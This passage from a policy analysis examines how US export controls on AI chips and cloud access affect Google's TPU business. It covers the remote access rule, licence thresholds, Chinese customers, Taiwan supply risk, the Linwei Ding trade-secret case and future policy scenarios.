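When describing the new control, BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in the rule's summary and to data centres "wherever located" in the background section. TPUs in the United States appear to stay outside the control under either description, because the licence requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Google does none of these when it brings a TPU from Taiwan to Iowa and rents it to a company in Beijing.

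The chips a Chinese customer rents in the United States could still affect what it can rent abroad. Suppose it rents 300 Ironwood chips in Iowa and another 100 in Tokyo. If the two sites are linked and BIS counts US data centres towards the total, that total is about 14.8 million TPP, and Google would need a licence to provide the chips in Tokyo.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could then require a licence before a Chinese company used a TPU in Iowa over the internet, even though the chip had never left the United States. The bill would not impose that requirement itself, so nothing would change for Google until BIS wrote new regulations. The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for restricting rentals of chips abroad,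 where it now has to rely on controlling the movement and use of the hardware.

The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by the data centre services company Introl. The bill does not seem to have become law. If it hasn't when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, as they did after the House passed an earlier version in September 2024.

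### Should the US control cloud access?

Supporters of cloud controls argue that a company needs computation to train a model, and that it makes little difference who owns the chips. BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a step towards closing loopholes that China had used for years. The Indonesian and Japanese rentals are good evidence for this view, since INF Tech and Tencent could not have bought the same chips without a licence.

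Opponents can answer that renting is safer than selling. A Chinese company can't take rented chips apart or pass them to the military, and the provider can cut it off at any time. But this advantage lasts only until the model is trained, because the customer can then copy the weights and run the model in China for as long as it likes. The weights of DeepSeek's V3, for example, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

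BIS also argues that advanced models could help China develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. The threshold is a crude way to prevent this, because most large customers have commercial purposes and it restricts a video app as much as a weapons laboratory. BIS can consider the purpose when it reviews a licence application, and it has already exempted recommender systems. But it will often have to rely on what the customer says, since the same chips can run either kind of work.

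Critics also object that the controls will help China's own chip industry. A company that can't rent TPUs or Nvidia chips may rent Huawei's instead, which gives Huawei more money and more experience with demanding customers. Supporters reply that Chinese chipmakers can already sell nearly everything they produce, so extra demand won't lead them to make many more chips. This reply is convincing as long as Chinese chips are scarce. If Chinese factories catch up with demand, cloud controls will send Chinese chipmakers customers whom Google could have served.

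Checking who their customers are is also a burden for cloud companies. An owner can hide behind several layers of companies, and a provider that guesses wrong may lose access to new chips. The threshold limits this burden, since a university or a small start-up will rarely rent 300 Ironwood chips. A customer that rents that many spends millions of dollars a year, so it is reasonable to expect Google to find out who owns it.

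The gap for US data centres is harder to defend if the aim is to deny China computing power. A Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia could move the same work to Iowa, where Google has far more TPUs. One argument for leaving this route open is that US authorities can inspect a data centre and get a court order for its records much more easily in Iowa than abroad. But BIS does not yet require Google to report what its Chinese customers do there. In January 2024 it proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

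## How exposed is Google's TPU business to China policy?

Google has little TPU revenue to lose in mainland China, where it is not known to have sold the chips and has no cloud region. Losing the large Chinese customers that use its cloud outside the mainland would probably cost it at most a few per cent of cloud revenue, though Google does not publish how much they spend. A long interruption of chip supplies from Taiwan would cost it far more.

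### Could Google sell TPUs in China?

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that stay below two limits:

- a TPP of 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) of 6,500 gigabytes per second

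BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. Google's published figures put Trillium within both limits, with a TPP of 14,688 and a bandwidth of about 1,640 GB/s. Ironwood exceeds both, at 36,912 and about 7,400 GB/s, and the eighth-generation chips far exceed the TPP limit. The newest TPU Google could offer China is therefore Trillium, which is two generations old.

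The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for a server that goes straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, and for one that goes to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Google would have to bring the chips to the US first, where an independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment. The US government also wants a share of the proceeds, 25% for the H200 according to The Information. In parallel, it raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so Google might have to pay a tariff on Trillium.

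The volume condition would be a bigger obstacle. For each product, the total TPP that a company exports to China can't exceed 50% of what it has shipped to US customers. If Google had sold 10,000 Trillium chips to US customers, it could send 5,000 to China. But Google has mostly installed Trillium in its own data centres and rented it out, and those chips probably don't count as shipped to customers. The best-known hardware orders are for Ironwood, which counts only towards an Ironwood allowance, so Google's allowance for Trillium could be close to zero.

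Google would also have to certify that the exports would not delay any US order for its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from chips meant for US users. That is hard to promise while demand for TPUs exceeds supply.

Google would also have to describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and confirm that the chips are not for military use. A buyer that rents out computing power would need BIS's permission to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application. Alibaba runs a cloud business and has published the weights of many of its models, so it might not be able to publish the weights of any model trained on these chips.

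Google does not appear to have applied for a licence to sell TPUs in China, or to have announced that it won't.

### Would the Chinese government allow the purchases?

Nvidia's experience suggests that a US licence would not be enough for Google to sell TPUs in China. By mid-May 2026 the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips per licence. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Nvidia had not delivered any of them, because the Chinese government had told the country's technology companies to wait. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) cites the Chinese government's security concerns.

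The government has said nothing comparable about TPUs, but it would have less reason to make an exception for them. Trillium's TPP is close to the H200's, but Trillium has only about a third of the memory bandwidth and less than a quarter of the memory. Chinese developers have also written most of their software for Nvidia or Huawei chips and would have to adapt it for TPUs.

### What Google could lose in cloud revenue

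Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that Google had also dropped a plan for a separate cloud service that could have operated there. Google made both decisions before the chip controls existed, so the controls are not why it lacks a mainland cloud business.

Google's Chinese cloud customers rent capacity outside mainland China, and Alphabet's accounts don't show how much they pay. Alphabet reports revenue for four regions and doesn't list China separately. According to OpenCapital (2026), a financial data site, Asia-Pacific brought in $19.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about 16% of the total. That figure includes advertising, and Alphabet doesn't break down cloud revenue by region.

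Tencent's deal to rent 15,000 Nvidia chips in Osaka is worth $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Google Cloud's revenue was $30.71 billion in the third quarter, or about $123 billion at an annual rate, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If Google had won Tencent's contract and received all the money in one year, its cloud revenue would have been about 1% higher.

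The Tencent deal works out at $80,000 per chip. An Ironwood chip has about the same TPP as one of Tencent's, so at that price the 325 Ironwood chips that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence would bring in about $26 million. Google would need dozens of such customers to match the Tencent deal.

Google could also recover some of the lost revenue by moving Chinese customers to its US data centres, which the remote access rule does not appear to cover. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026) lists $195.3 billion of property, equipment and leases in the United States at the end of 2025 and $66.5 billion abroad, so roughly three quarters of its physical assets are in the US. Google can also reassign the chips when a Chinese customer leaves. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google still keeps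 most TPUs for itself.

This would change if demand for AI fell. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* warns that a downturn could leave the company with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Chinese customers would then be worth more to Google than they are during a shortage.

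### Taiwan and Chinese retaliation

Google depends on TSMC for every recent TPU, and TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing and packaging in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In its annual report, Alphabet says only a "small number of qualified suppliers" can provide specialised AI chips, and that a long disruption could limit its ability to train models and serve cloud customers. Alphabet lists armed conflict and export controls among possible causes of shortages, but does not name Taiwan or TSMC in that passage.

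Google Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by about $5.9 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of that growth came from software, but much of it required new chips. A blockade of Taiwan that stopped chip deliveries for a few months could put several billion dollars of growth at risk, compared with $1.2 billion for Tencent's whole contract. Google's existing TPUs would keep working, and Nvidia, which also relies on TSMC, would face the same shortage.

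China can also disrupt chipmaking without acting against Taiwan. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in chipmaking machines, hard drives and cooling fans. In October 2025 it announced export controls on them, including case-by-case review of exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, a range that includes all recent TPUs. It suspended those controls a month later, initially for one year, as part of a trade truce with the US. Such controls would affect Google mainly through its suppliers, and would hurt its competitors too.

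Chinese regulators can target Google specifically. In February 2025, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Google just as new US tariffs took effect. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had dropped it. Google has few operations in mainland China, but Chinese exporters buy Google advertising to reach customers abroad, and Chinese phone makers use its Android software. Advertising and Android probably give the Chinese government more leverage over Google than TPUs do.

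### The Linwei Ding case

Chip licences also do little to stop the theft of designs. Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while a Chinese start-up was recruiting him. The files described the architecture of TPUs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding later founded a company in Shanghai and told investors that he could build a supercomputer like Google's.

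A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, each carrying a maximum sentence of ten years. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

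Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three related funds and companies. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

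Sending TPU designs to China without a licence can break export rules, but someone stealing them will ignore that requirement. The foundry rules are more useful against theft because they make it hard for a Chinese company to have a copied TPU made at TSMC. But they can't stop the company from using what it learns about networking and software to connect Chinese chips.

### Do the controls hurt Google less than Nvidia?

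US export controls have almost certainly hurt Google less than Nvidia and AMD so far, because Google had no comparable sales to lose. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. When the US began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, the company could not ship $2.5 billion worth of them, according to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach*. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on a similar chip.

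The controls may even have helped Google a little. Chip designers compete for limited manufacturing capacity, as Alphabet notes in its annual report, so each chip Nvidia doesn't make for China could leave room for a TPU. Google is also exempt from the new licence requirement in Malaysia and four other countries, which gives it an advantage over local competitors.

The comparison looks less favourable to Google if it includes business that Google might have won. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Without controls, some of these companies might have rented or bought TPUs in large numbers. Nvidia has licences for the H200, whereas Google's best chips are above the limits and it may have almost no allowance for Trillium.

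Google is also becoming more like Nvidia as it sells TPU systems to other companies. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026. *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google has been courting cloud providers that Nvidia backs. Google will have to check those providers' customers, as Nvidia does, and also the customers of its own large cloud business, which Nvidia mostly avoids.

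### If US policy loosens or tightens

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, sets out two directions for US policy. The research firm measures each by how much more computing power the US would have than Chinese companies, including what those companies rent abroad.

In the looser scenario, President Trump strikes a deal that steers Chinese demand for US chips to the largest American cloud companies. The US lead falls from a peak of 7 times in 2027 to 5 times in 2030, or to 3 times if China also makes many more of its own chips. Google would clearly benefit, since Chinese companies that now rent from local operators in Asia would have to rent from Google or its American competitors. Five contracts the size of Tencent's would add about 5% to Google Cloud's current annual revenue, even if customers paid for them all in one year.

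In the tighter scenario, the government enforces the remote access rule strictly, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The US lead in 2027 is 12-fold instead of 6-fold. By 2030 it is 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows fast. Google would lose large Chinese rentals abroad. If Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could restrict rentals in Iowa too, which would leave Google nowhere to move those customers.

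Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation. There are already signs of tightening. On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six other South-east Asian entities to its list of restricted companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers. In that case, Google could keep its smaller Chinese customers but would find it risky to build data centres for large ones, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and BIS can change the rules well before then.
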